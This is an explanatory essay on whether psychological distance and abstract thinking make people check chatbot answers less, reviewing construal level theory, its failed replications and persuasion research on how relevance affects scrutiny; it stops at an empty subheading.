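# Psychological distance and over-trust in chatbot answers: do people check less when a question is distant or abstract?

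## What psychological distance, over-trust and checking mean here

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. A trip next year is more psychologically distant than the same trip next week. Suppose a person in the United States asks a chatbot whether visitors to Egypt can get a visa at the airport, and receives a short, confident answer. If the flight is next week, that person would probably check the answer, because looking at the embassy's website takes a minute and a mistake could ruin the holiday. If the trip is only a loose plan for next year, many people would accept the answer without checking it.

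Construal level theory might explain the difference. According to the theory, greater distance leads to more abstract thinking, and a person who thinks abstractly may be less inclined to check details. If so, people would miss more of a chatbot's mistakes on distant matters than on near ones, and researchers could perhaps measure that lapse as a risk of the assistants already in use. But the traveller with a year to spare also has good reason not to check, because the rules may change, the trip may never happen, and there is plenty of time to look the matter up later. Most of the difficulty in this subject is telling the lapse apart from a reasonable decision not to check, which requires distinguishing several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

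### Distance and construal level

The main statement of the theory is *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. They measure distance from the self in the present, and a thing can be distant in time, in space, socially, or in likelihood. *Climate Change From a Distance* summarizes these dimensions as when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. In *Understanding How Psychological Distance Influences User Preferences in Conversational versus Web Search*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2024) wrote a near and a far version of a holiday for each dimension: a trip next week or next year, to a nearby or a faraway country, for a close friend or a stranger on an online forum, and with plane tickets in hand or only as a possibility.

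Psychological distance is how far away something feels, so a map or a calendar measures it only roughly. Someone whose parents live in Cairo may feel closer to Egypt than to the next county.

Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person thinks of something. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest is likely to picture well-dressed people and think about the value of celebrating a couple's love, which is a high construal level. The day before, the guest wonders what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony, which is a low construal level. The difference is often between thinking about why and thinking about how. *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* gives the example of being environmentally friendly, which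 a person can think of as improving the world (why) or as saving water and cycling to work (how).

Psychological distance and construal level (how abstractly someone thinks about something) are separate quantities. Someone can plan next year's trip down to the train times, or leave tomorrow with only a vague wish to get away. Construal level theory is the claim that distance prompts abstract thought and that abstract thought makes things feel more distant. *The Long and Winding Road to Uncertainty* compares this to seeing the forest from afar and the trees from close by. When Calderon and colleagues tested the claim on 11,775 people, they found only limited evidence for it.

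### What exactly is distant

A conversation with a chatbot contains at least three things that can be distant or abstract: the subject of the question, the wording of the answer, and the chatbot itself as a source. One of these can easily be distant or abstract when the others are not.

A chatbot's answer about a remote place can be precise and easy to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment on when people verify what a chatbot tells them, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked which country has the most forest per head and which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. These subjects are distant for most people, but each answer is a single name (Suriname, at the time of the experiment, and Colombia) that anyone with a browser can check quickly. By contrast, a person who describes two weeks of stomach pain might be told that many factors affect digestion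 and that balance is important. The subject is very close to that person, but the answer is so abstract that it contains almost nothing to look up.

The chatbot can feel near or distant whatever the subject. Some people see it as a remote machine, others as a friendly adviser. Yazan and colleagues gave participants the same questions but assigned some a warm chatbot and others a neutral one. This varies something like the social distance of the source without changing the subject.

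The hypothesis is that people check answers less when the subject of the question is distant. Evidence about an answer's wording or source bears on this only indirectly and can mislead. If people check a vague answer less often than a precise one, the most likely explanation is that the vague answer gives them less to check. If they check a friendly chatbot less often than a cold one, closeness to the chatbot has reduced checking, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis would suggest.

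### Trust, reliance and checking

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people use automatic systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is a person's expectation that something will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, which for a chatbot means more confidence in its answers than its accuracy warrants. If a chatbot is right four times in five, a user who feels certain of every answer over-trusts it, even if all the answers they get that day happen to be right.

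Reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it, whatever the person feels about it. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a system and still have no time to engage it. People may also rely on answers they trust little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance besides trust. A student ten minutes from a deadline, for example, may well copy out an answer with little faith in it.

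Over-reliance is adopting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. A programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a security hole is over-relying. One of Lee and See's examples of misplaced reliance is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Checking is any act meant to test an answer, such as opening a source, searching elsewhere or asking the chatbot for its evidence. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) imagine an answer that refers to an agency's official notice and says applications are due Friday. A user who asks where that date appears is checking. A user who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging the answer, and has perhaps already checked it elsewhere. Biswas and Lin classify a user who simply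 carries on as having accepted the answer. This label is based only on the transcript, and the user may have opened the agency's website in another window, so carrying on does not establish that they trusted the answer.

A credibility rating is a person's stated judgment of how accurate, authentic or believable some information is. Yang and colleagues, for instance, collected such ratings on sliders from 1 to 100. Somebody can still open the source after giving a rating of 90, or skip it after giving a 50. Higher ratings on distant questions would therefore not establish whether people check those answers less.

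### When an unchecked answer is a mistake

Accepting a correct answer without checking it is not an error, since the person gets the right answer and saves time. But it isn't proof of good judgment either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a user who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well merely by complying. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

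Skipping a check can be reasonable even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Roughly, a check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, q is the probability that the check would reveal the mistake in time, L is the loss from acting on the mistake, and c is the cost of the check in time and effort. Say the visa answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the embassy's website would expose a mistake nine times in ten, and a mistake would cost 1,000 dollars in lost bookings. The check is then worth 45 dollars, far more than a few minutes of most people's time. If the same answer only settles a one-dollar bet over dinner, the check is worth less than five cents.

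*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) examines such decisions for AI models that can test a collaborator before depending on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In one of those, the test carried a penalty of 0.30 and lowered the expected loss by only 0.046. The same arithmetic applies to people, who also meet far more claims than they could test. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain something worth checking.

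### Four things that usually come with distance

Distant questions tend to differ from near ones in ways that determine whether checking is worthwhile. Biswas and Lin note more generally that the value of another check differs for familiar, consequential and hard-to-verify tasks. Sensible people would therefore probably check distant questions less often, and this is a lapse only if it persists once those differences are removed. The distance effect on checking is the difference in checking between distant and near questions when stakes, familiarity and ease of checking are equal. The questions must also be of the same kind, because a general question gives people less to check than a factual one.

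Distant questions often have low stakes. A wrong answer about a trip that may happen next year matters little today. But a 30-year-old who asks a chatbot about a pension fund's fees is asking about money 35 years away, and a wrong answer could be very expensive. If that person doesn't check the answer, the reason can't be that little money is at stake. It might be that the loss matters less to them, since people often care less about a loss the later it comes. An experimenter can make the sums of money equal in a near and a far question. Making people care equally is harder, and it isn't clear that an experimenter should try, because caring less about remote losses may be part of the effect of distance.

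Distant things are also usually unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity could make people check more or less. A person who knows nothing about Sudan will not notice that a figure for its population is absurd, and so has no reason to look it up. But the same ignorance may make the person uneasy enough to check. *The Long and Winding Road to Uncertainty* examines the link between spatial distance and feelings of uncertainty. Distance and familiarity are hard to separate. If an emigrant asks about a home town on another continent, the town is far away but entirely familiar. It may not feel distant, in which case familiarity has reduced the psychological distance itself. The two are easier to separate when someone asks about a new tax form for their own household, which is near but unfamiliar.

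Questions also differ in how hard their answers are to check. A phone call can confirm whether the local pharmacy is open, but nobody can yet verify next summer's exchange rate. Near questions can be just as hard to check. No web page will say why one particular knee hurts, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that appropriate reliance is difficult to define and score when people seek health information. Sometimes distance in time causes the difficulty. For example, a museum may not have published next year's calendar, so nobody can check whether it will open on a given day. Comparing forecasts therefore cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of difficulty. A fair test needs facts that already exist, such as a fee now in force, attached to a near plan in one version and a far plan in the other.

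Finally, people tend to ask general questions about distant things and factual questions about near ones. A year before a trip, a traveller might ask what Egypt is like, and a week before it, when the airport bus runs. The question about Egypt has no single right answer to look up. But a general question can concern something near (how to comfort a sister this evening), and a question about something abstract can be strictly factual, such as Yazan and colleagues' question about the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right (2009). Generality is a hard case because distance may cause it as well as occur alongside it. If distance leads people to ask vaguer questions, and they check the answers to vaguer questions less, then an experiment that fixes the wording of the question removes one way that distance reduces checking. Records of real use include this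 effect, but mix it with everything else that affects checking.

### The argument in four premises

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Calderon and colleagues estimate d = 0.04 for spatial distance, with an interval from -0.03 to 0.11, which includes zero and excludes a large effect.

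The case for a lapse in checking then runs as follows.

1. Distance makes thought more abstract. Calderon and colleagues call this the direct effect of distance, as opposed to its downstream consequences for judgment and behaviour. Large experiments that vary distance and find a d close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, would refute it.
2. More abstract thought changes how people judge information, and in particular makes them less critical of it. Yang and colleagues reason that people who think abstractly overlook specific drawbacks and look for support more than for opposition. The premise fails if people whom an experimenter has led to think abstractly judge information as strictly as everyone else, or more strictly.
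3. The change carries over to chatbots. It might not, since a chatbot is neither a person nor a news site, and users bring their own expectations to it. An effect that appears with human sources and disappears or reverses with chatbots, under otherwise equal conditions, would count against the premise.
4. The change in judgment reduces actual checking. Equal rates of observed checking on near and distant questions, with the four companions of distance held constant, would refute this premise even if people rated the distant answers as more credible.

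Each premise depends on the one before it, so the explanation fails if any premise is false. People might still check less on distant questions, because distance could reduce checking in some other way. For example, remote mistakes may be harder to picture, even if distance doesn't change how abstractly people think. Counting checks on well-matched near and far questions would also detect that effect, so it is more useful than any amount of evidence on the first three premises.

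## Whether distance makes people think more abstractly

Construal level theory starts from the idea that people directly experience only themselves, here and now, and have to construct everything else in their minds (*Construal-level theory of psychological distance*).

According to the theory, people think about distant things more abstractly because general features are more stable than details. People usually know less about a distant event than a near one, and much of what they know could still change. Someone planning a dinner for next year can't know the menu or who will be ill that evening, but can be fairly confident that friends will eat together. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, give the example of asking somebody to play a CD, which works only where people own CDs, while a request to play some music makes sense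 almost anywhere. Time, space, social distance and likelihood are all measured from the self, so distance on any of the four should make thought more abstract.

### The classic experiments

Psychologists most often measure abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a list of 25 everyday activities that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. For each activity, participants pick the description they prefer from two options, a concrete one about how it is done and an abstract one about why. For locking a door, the options are putting a key in the lock and securing the house. A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they pick.

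In 1998, Liberman and Trope gave 32 people 19 of these activities on paper. Some imagined doing them tomorrow and others next year. The people who imagined next year picked more abstract descriptions (d = 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.66). With a difference this large, a randomly chosen person from the next-year group would answer more abstractly than one from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time.

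Fujita and colleagues tested spatial distance in 2006 with 68 students at a university in New York City. The students imagined having moved to a new apartment, either just outside New York and under 3 miles away, or just outside Los Angeles and over 3,000 miles away. They then chose descriptions for 13 activities in that apartment. The effect was d = 0.55, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.03. (The published article describes a different task, helping a friend move. Calderon and colleagues discovered the discrepancy when they obtained the original materials.)

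Both results support the theory, but the intervals are so wide that the true effects could be trivial or very large. Experiments this small rarely detect an effect unless the sample happens to show a large one, so if researchers publish mainly positive results, the published effects will be too large on average.

### How much of the early evidence was publication bias

Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of the direct effect of distance on abstraction. The average effect was 0.475, on a scale almost identical to d, with an interval from 0.405 to 0.545. They also found a medium-sized effect in a separate analysis of judgments and behaviour.

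Some details support the theory. Laboratories with no tie to its founders, Trope and Liberman, found effects as large as those found by the founders' students and colleagues (0.482 against 0.469). Among experiments on time, effects were larger when the near and far dates were further apart, a pattern that publication bias alone would not obviously produce. But the effect was smaller when researchers presented the distance as real (0.35) rather than imaginary (0.55). The smaller figure is probably more relevant to chatbot use, since many of the trips and pensions people ask about are real.

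Soderberg and colleagues also checked for missing studies. In an unbiased literature, the results of small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Here the scatter was lopsided, as if small studies with weak results were missing. A standard correction added 39 hypothetical studies to balance the scatter, which lowered the average effect to 0.299. Soderberg and colleagues were reluctant to adopt the lower figure because differences between studies can also make the scatter lopsided. They added that unreliable questionnaires make effects look smaller than they are, and they treated this underestimate as offsetting any possible overestimate from missing studies. That is a weak defence of the higher figure, because the two errors may not be similar in size.

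Schimmack (2022) gave a harsher assessment in *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, a blog post that is more careful than its title suggests. He collected 3,970 test statistics from 200 articles on construal level and estimated from their distribution that only 14% of the tests researchers ran should have been statistically significant. The estimate for Trope's own articles was also 14%, but 74% of the tests in them were significant. A gap that large suggests that many unsuccessful tests went unreported. The method is crude because it counts every statistic in an article, including those unrelated to the theory. Schimmack also predicted that a large replication project, then in preparation, would find effects below d = 0.2, even if its sample was big enough to make them significant.

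In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 data and, according to Calderon and colleagues, estimated a direct effect near zero after correcting for bias. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the technique averages over several statistical models, including one in which the effect is exactly zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the same blog as Schimmack's, argues that this pulls estimates towards zero even when an effect is real. Critics of the older literature disagree about how to correct it, and the corrected estimate ranges from roughly 0 to 0.3 depending on the method.

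New data are more informative than another correction. In a preregistered experiment, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood ran one with 485 students, reported in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* Ledgerwood had worked on the 2015 analysis, and the three now thought it had probably overestimated the effect. Participants entered the date one day or one year ahead, spent a minute imagining their life then, and filled in the Behavior Identification Form. Out of 25 abstract descriptions, the distant group picked 13.88 on average and the near group 12.60, a difference of d = 0.276 (interval 0.097 to 0.455).

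Sánchez and colleagues also list earlier experiments that used the same form. The three smallest, with 26 to 34 people each, had effects between 0.68 and 0.88. One with 150 people had an effect of 0.34. The largest, an unpublished experiment with 897 people, had an effect in the opposite direction (-0.18).

### The multilab study

Schimmack had in mind the replication project by Calderon and colleagues, which appeared in April 2026 in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*. It was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before anyone collected data. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people, whose average age was about 22. Each person completed either the near or the distant version of one of four experiments.

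The experiments on time closely followed Liberman and Trope's, and those on space closely followed Fujita and colleagues'. Laboratories replaced New York and Los Angeles with their own city and a distant one in the same country, so participants in Gothenburg imagined an apartment outside either Gothenburg or Kiruna, over 1,200 km away. Calderon and colleagues found no suitable original study for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same design. For social distance, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities of Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or of Paul, who is 44 and shares none. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend who would move only if a job application succeeded, which had either a 95% or a 5% chance of happening.

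| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Effect on abstraction (d) | 95% interval | Original effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | tomorrow | next year | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Space | own city | distant city | 0.04 | -0.03 to 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Social | similar person | dissimilar person | -0.27 | -0.34 to -0.19 | no direct original |
| Likelihood | 95% chance | 5% chance | 0.03 | -0.05 to 0.11 | no direct original |

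Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction with an interval that excluded zero, and it was 9% as large as the original effect. People who imagined next year picked an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow picked 9.09. A random person from the next-year group would outscore one from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Five of the 19 activities showed a clear shift towards abstraction, but five others showed a clear shift away from it.

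Schimmack's prediction was right for all four distances. The results varied between laboratories little more than chance would produce, so it is unlikely that the effect was large in some laboratories and absent in others.

### Why social distance appeared to work backwards

People described the activities of someone like themselves more abstractly than those of someone unlike themselves. Taken at face value, this result on social distance contradicts the theory, so it needs a separate explanation.

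The cause was probably the questionnaire, whose abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than its concrete ones. For instance, it describes resisting temptation as either saying no or showing moral courage. A reviewer of the plan warned that participants might choose the more flattering description for a person they felt close to, however abstractly they were thinking. Calderon and colleagues then asked about 600 other people to rate how positive the descriptions were, and they rated the abstract ones considerably more positive (d = 0.67 when they rated each description alone, and 0.75 when they compared the two). Data from an earlier experiment on social distance suggested that this would not distort the results, so the project used the questionnaire unchanged.

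Participants favoured the abstract description of Hannah's actions mainly where it was the more positive one, which distorted the results. Calderon and colleagues estimated that if both descriptions of an activity were equally positive, the effect of social distance would be d = 0.006, with an interval from -0.05 to 0.07. So the experiment provides no evidence that either social closeness or social distance makes people think more abstractly.

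The same correction raised the effect for time from 0.08 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19, which slightly helps the theory. The effects for space and likelihood both stayed at about 0.03.

### An audit of twenty studies

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the Budapest meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reported replications of 20 published studies drawn at random. The random draw avoided a problem with replicating just two famous experiments, which may be unrepresentative. Each replication used 2.5 times the original number of participants, for a total of 6,513 people. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, which corresponds to a d below about 0.2.

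The audit doesn't seem to have been published in full, so outsiders can't yet check which studies it included or how closely it followed them. The 19 failures also don't show that all 19 effects are zero, because the audit averaged about 326 people per study, and a simple two-group experiment of that size would miss a true effect of 0.2 more than half the time. But the random selection makes it hard to argue that Calderon and colleagues were merely unlucky in their choice of experiments.

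Replications of the theory's further predictions about judgment have also produced small or mixed results. *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation* (McCarthy, 2018) repeated an experiment from a 2011 paper that McCarthy co-wrote. In the original, participants read that a student was warm or cold, along with six other traits, and the word affected their impressions more when the student had supposedly attended the university ten years earlier. In the replication, across eight samples and 1,069 people, the effect of distance was 0.10, down from 0.41, with an interval that just included zero. McCarthy concluded that the effect was probably real but small. In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, four larger studies found no systematic effect of distance in time on how harshly people judge wrongdoing, although social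 distance did have the predicted effect.

### Replies from defenders of the theory

The main defence is *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal. It attributes the failed replication to inattentive participants, participants working in a non-native language, poor translations, and weak or confusing ways of varying distance. It also reports a reanalysis of part of the data and a new experiment, both of which show an effect of time.

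Inattention can explain only a little. When Calderon and colleagues removed the roughly 17% of participants who could not correctly answer a question about the distance they had just imagined, the effect of time stayed at 0.08, though its interval now included zero. One multiple-choice question won't catch everyone who wasn't paying attention. But if attentive people show the original effect of 0.92 and inattentive people show none, about nine in ten participants must have ignored the instructions to produce an average of 0.08.

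The complaint about language would be stronger if some languages had produced the expected result, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign that country or language changed the effects. Their comparison can't isolate cases such as a foreign student who took the English version in Australia, so language could still have weakened the effects slightly.

It is harder to judge whether the distances were too weak. In checks by Calderon and colleagues, people rated the far versions as more distant than the near ones by 0.98 to 1.98 standard deviations. The commentary's objection that these checks did not test the actual manipulations is partly fair. People rated how distant "something taking place tomorrow" feels, outside the task itself, and a participant choosing between two descriptions of brushing teeth may soon forget that the brushing happens next year. The experiment by Sánchez and colleagues,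 in which participants spent a minute imagining, suggests that a more absorbing method might work better. But the effect reported in 1998 was more than ten times as large as the new one, and that experiment used the same bare instruction. Laboratories whose participants saw a bigger difference in distance also did not find bigger effects on abstraction.

I would not expect attention or wording to close the gap, and the measure itself is a more serious worry.

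The Behavior Identification Form measures only whether people describe actions by why or how they are done. The theory also treats broad categories, among other things, as abstract, and distance might affect how broadly people categorize without changing which of two descriptions of locking a door they choose. The form can detect changes in abstraction, though. When experimenters told people to think of events abstractly or concretely, scores differed by d = 1.42. Calderon and colleagues tested four other measures in the same way, and none worked as intended on a computer. A better questionnaire may yet reveal a larger effect of distance, but much of the older support for the theory came from the Behavior Identification Form.

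Defenders can also argue that distance produces abstraction only under certain conditions. They may be right, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, recommends revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures. But even if the effect holds under those conditions in the laboratory, it would do little to support the argument about chatbots unless users commonly meet the same conditions. Somebody who asks a chatbot about next year's holiday, for example, does not first spend a minute imagining their life at that time.

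The two sides disagree less about time than the tone of their dispute suggests. The intervals of Sánchez and colleagues and of Calderon and colleagues overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, and the estimate corrected for positive wording, 0.12, lies in that range. It is therefore plausible that distance in time makes people think slightly more abstractly. The large experiments provide no good evidence that spatial distance, social distance or likelihood has any effect.

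### Distance without abstraction

Small effects become smaller still when they have to pass through a second step. Suppose distance raises abstraction by *a* standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction lowers checking by *b* standard deviations. In a simple linear model, the total fall in checking is

total = a × b + k

where *k* is whatever distance does to checking by other routes. If *b* is 0.5, which would be a strong link, then an *a* of 0.12 reduces checking by only 0.06 standard deviations through abstraction. Even the 0.276 of Sánchez and colleagues would give just 0.14.

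None of these experiments measured *k*. People might check a distant answer less because it doesn't seem relevant yet, or because they have little motivation to get it right, even if they think about it just as concretely. Calderon and colleagues describe a similar problem in the older literature, where distance appears to have large effects on judgment and behaviour that such a small change in abstraction could hardly produce. Perhaps those effects are inflated too, as McCarthy's replication suggests for one of them. If some are real, distance probably produces them by some means other than abstraction.

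## Whether distance changes how people judge information and its sources

The second premise needs its own evidence, because people who think abstractly are not necessarily careless. Psychologists have tested how people judge near and distant information using news items, trivia, campaign statements and recorded speeches, but not chatbot answers. Their work suggests that people may believe information more when its abstractness fits its distance, examine information less when it doesn't affect them, and trust a source less when it feels remote.

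These accounts lead to different predictions about checking. For example, someone in Leeds might read online that Osaka has made its buses free for everyone over 65, and could confirm this on the city's website in a minute or two.

### Fit between abstractness and distance

If people think about distant things abstractly, then abstract information about those things should be easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and people tend to treat it as a sign that a statement is true. A reader in Leeds would then find it more believable that Osaka is making travel fairer for older people than that pensioners there must tap a green card at the front door of the bus. If the report were about Leeds, the green card version would seem truer.

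For *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages*, Sungur, Hartmann and van Koningsbruggen recruited 179 people online and analysed the answers of 143, after removing those who had ignored instructions, taken a break or read implausibly fast. To put participants in an abstract or a concrete frame of mind, the researchers asked them either why or how they would improve their health, and then asked the same question about what they had just written, four times in a row. Asking "why" leads towards general aims such as being happy, and asking "how" leads towards details such as searching for a gym. Everyone then read a fictional news item about an older woman who gave birth to a heavy baby, either in the United States, where the participants lived, or in Suriname. They rated how believable the item was from 1 to 7.

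| Place in the news item | Abstract frame of mind | Concrete frame of mind | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suriname | 4.78 | 3.84 | 0.49, significant |
| United States | 3.52 | 4.19 | 0.34, not significant |

Only half of the prediction held. Abstract thinking made the distant story more believable, but concrete thinking did not reliably make the near one more believable. Sungur and colleagues suggest that the United States is too large to feel near, and their participants' ratings support this. Participants rated how close the event felt to where they were, giving the American version an average of 2.26 out of 7 and the Surinamese version 1.83. The researchers also offer an explanation unrelated to abstractness, which is that some Americans may have doubted the American story because they would have expected to hear about it already.

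The half of the result that held up is also weak evidence. Each group had only about 36 people, so the 95% interval around the effect size of 0.49 runs from just above zero to nearly 1, and everyone rated the same story. Abstract thinking also had no significant effect on belief overall, which is a bigger problem for the second premise. It raised belief in one story and, if anything, lowered it in the other, so it did not make people generally less critical.

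Fit also doesn't imply that people believe distant information more than near information. If people think abstractly about distant things and concretely about near ones, an abstract report about Osaka and a detailed report about Leeds both fit, and both should be more believable as a result.

In *It's Time to Vote*, Kim, Rao and Lee (2009) showed 92 students a statement from a fictional candidate for the US Senate, whose campaign would start either next week or in six months. One version discussed why politicians act, using the language of values and ideals, and the other discussed how they act, using the language of action and implementation. Students rated the "why" version higher when the campaign was six months away (4.32 against 3.65 out of 7) and the "how" version higher when it was a week away (4.30 against 3.88). The higher-rated version scored almost the same at both distances,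 so distance itself gave the candidate no advantage.

In a second experiment, 106 students imagined voting by post. The match mattered mainly to those who knew little about politics, and even among them the difference was significant only when the vote was months away. The prediction for near events therefore failed, as it had for the American news item. In a third experiment, with 88 students in Canada, the predictions for near and distant events both held. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to fluency and found that their measure of fluency explained part of it. But one of the three questions in that measure asked how convincing the message was, which is very close to asking whether the student liked it.

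Other research suggests that concreteness makes information more believable whatever its distance. In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that people judge a statement truer when it is worded concretely. Their participants were more inclined to believe "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens", presumably because it is easier to picture somebody writing. (Both are false, because Lessing wrote the play.) They also found that people in a concrete frame of mind gave higher truth ratings, contrary to the second premise. If abstract thinkers believe less, distance should make people more sceptical. In another experiment, they placed statements over a photograph of a landscape. Concrete statements seemed truer in the foreground and abstract ones in the background, as fit would predict.

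The effect of wording has not replicated well. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the first of these experiments in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019), using the original materials and a preregistered plan. Each person rated both concrete and abstract statements, so the effect size is the average difference within a person divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It was 0.48 among the 46 people in the original experiment, but 0.08 among 246 students who answered the replication on paper and 0.11 among 220 people who answered it online. The intervals for both replication samples included zero. FORRT's *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists no other replication of the 2010 article.

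Henderson and colleagues also looked for an effect of fit. Some of the original statements were about places near Switzerland, where Hansen and Wänke had worked, so the replication included new versions about places near its British and American participants. For example, a statement about the bridges of Hamburg became one about surveillance cameras in London. If fit mattered, concrete wording would raise ratings of near statements and lower ratings of distant ones. Among participants who answered on paper, it raised ratings on a six-point scale by 0.06 for near statements and 0.02 for distant ones; online, the increases were 0.05 and 0.06. These results don't support an effect of fit, although the comparison was exploratory and the statements were far less vivid than a photograph.

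The same data allow a rough test of whether distance itself makes information more believable. Averaged over both wordings, near statements scored 3.61 and distant ones 3.56 on paper, and both scored 3.57 online. There is no sign that people find claims about faraway places truer, though a small effect could have gone undetected because the near and distant statements were about different facts.

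A more recent experiment found some evidence of fit in charity appeals. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus, in *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials depends on ...*, asked 394 people, almost all German, to support holiday homes for children with cancer in either Germany or Japan. One appeal gave the number of new cases each year, and the other told the story of one little girl. For Germany, people were more willing to donate after reading the story than the statistics (3.00 against 2.63 on a seven-point scale), while for Japan they were slightly more willing after reading the statistics (2.20 against 1.99). The shift was statistically significant only after adjusting for whether people had given to cancer charities before. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus acknowledge that people may also identify more with a child from their own country.

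If fit does affect belief, checking should depend on the answer as much as on the question. People would check least when the subject is distant and the answer is abstract, and they would be more suspicious of a precise answer about the same subject. The reader in Leeds would be more likely to look up the green card than the vague promise of fairness, but that could equally be because there is less to look up in a vague promise.

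These experiments also differ from ordinary reading. Sungur and colleagues used a separate exercise to put people in an abstract frame of mind. In ordinary reading, the subject's distance would have to do this on its own, and in the multilab replication distance barely made people think more abstractly.

### Relevance to the reader

The best-known account of careless reading is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. In this model, which doesn't involve abstraction, people change their minds by two routes. On the central route, they think about the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call elaboration. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness and give the arguments little thought. People are more likely to take the central route when they are both motivated and able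 to think about the arguments, and one source of motivation is that the issue affects them personally.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students believed they were rating the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements. Each heard a statement arguing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Half were told the change would come the following year, and half were told it would come in ten years, long after they had left. The recording contained either eight strong arguments, with statistics about results at other universities, or eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers also told the students that the statement came from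 either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

The table below gives their average attitudes to the exam, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

| Recording | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | -0.12 |
| Weak arguments, commission | -0.38 | 0.25 |
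| Weak arguments, high-school class | -0.58 | -0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, the difference between strong and weak arguments shifted students' attitudes by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the source shifted them by only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, argument strength shifted attitudes by about 0.3 and the source by 0.7. Students who expected to escape the exam mildly favoured it when a commission supported it with weak arguments.

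Those students could recall as many arguments as the others, so they seem to have heard them without bothering to judge them. Chaiken (1980) had found something similar a year earlier. The number of arguments influenced people who cared about an issue, while the speaker's likability influenced people who didn't. Petty and colleagues objected that a long list of arguments can persuade even people who don't judge them, so they used eight arguments in both of their recordings.

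On this account, the reader in Leeds will probably not check the news about Osaka on the city's website. They will accept it if it comes from a well-known broadcaster and ignore it if it comes from an obscure blog. A reader whose 67-year-old mother lives in Osaka will probably check, even though the city is just as far away.

Of the three accounts, relevance gives the clearest reason to expect people to check distant information less, but checking less for this reason is also the least obviously a mistake. Most people in Leeds would lose almost nothing by being wrong about Osaka's buses, so a check isn't worth even a minute of their time. Petty and colleagues cite the argument that it may be irrational to scrutinise every message one receives. To show a mistake, an experimenter would need to find people who scrutinise less even though the issue affects them.

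The 1981 experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of relevance, because it varied both together. An exam ten years away was distant, and the students wouldn't have to take it. An experimenter could instead tell some first-year students that the exam would come at the end of this year, and others that it would come just before they graduate. All of them would have to take it, so a difference between the groups would be much better evidence that distance itself matters.

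#### Does relevance really make people scrutinise more?

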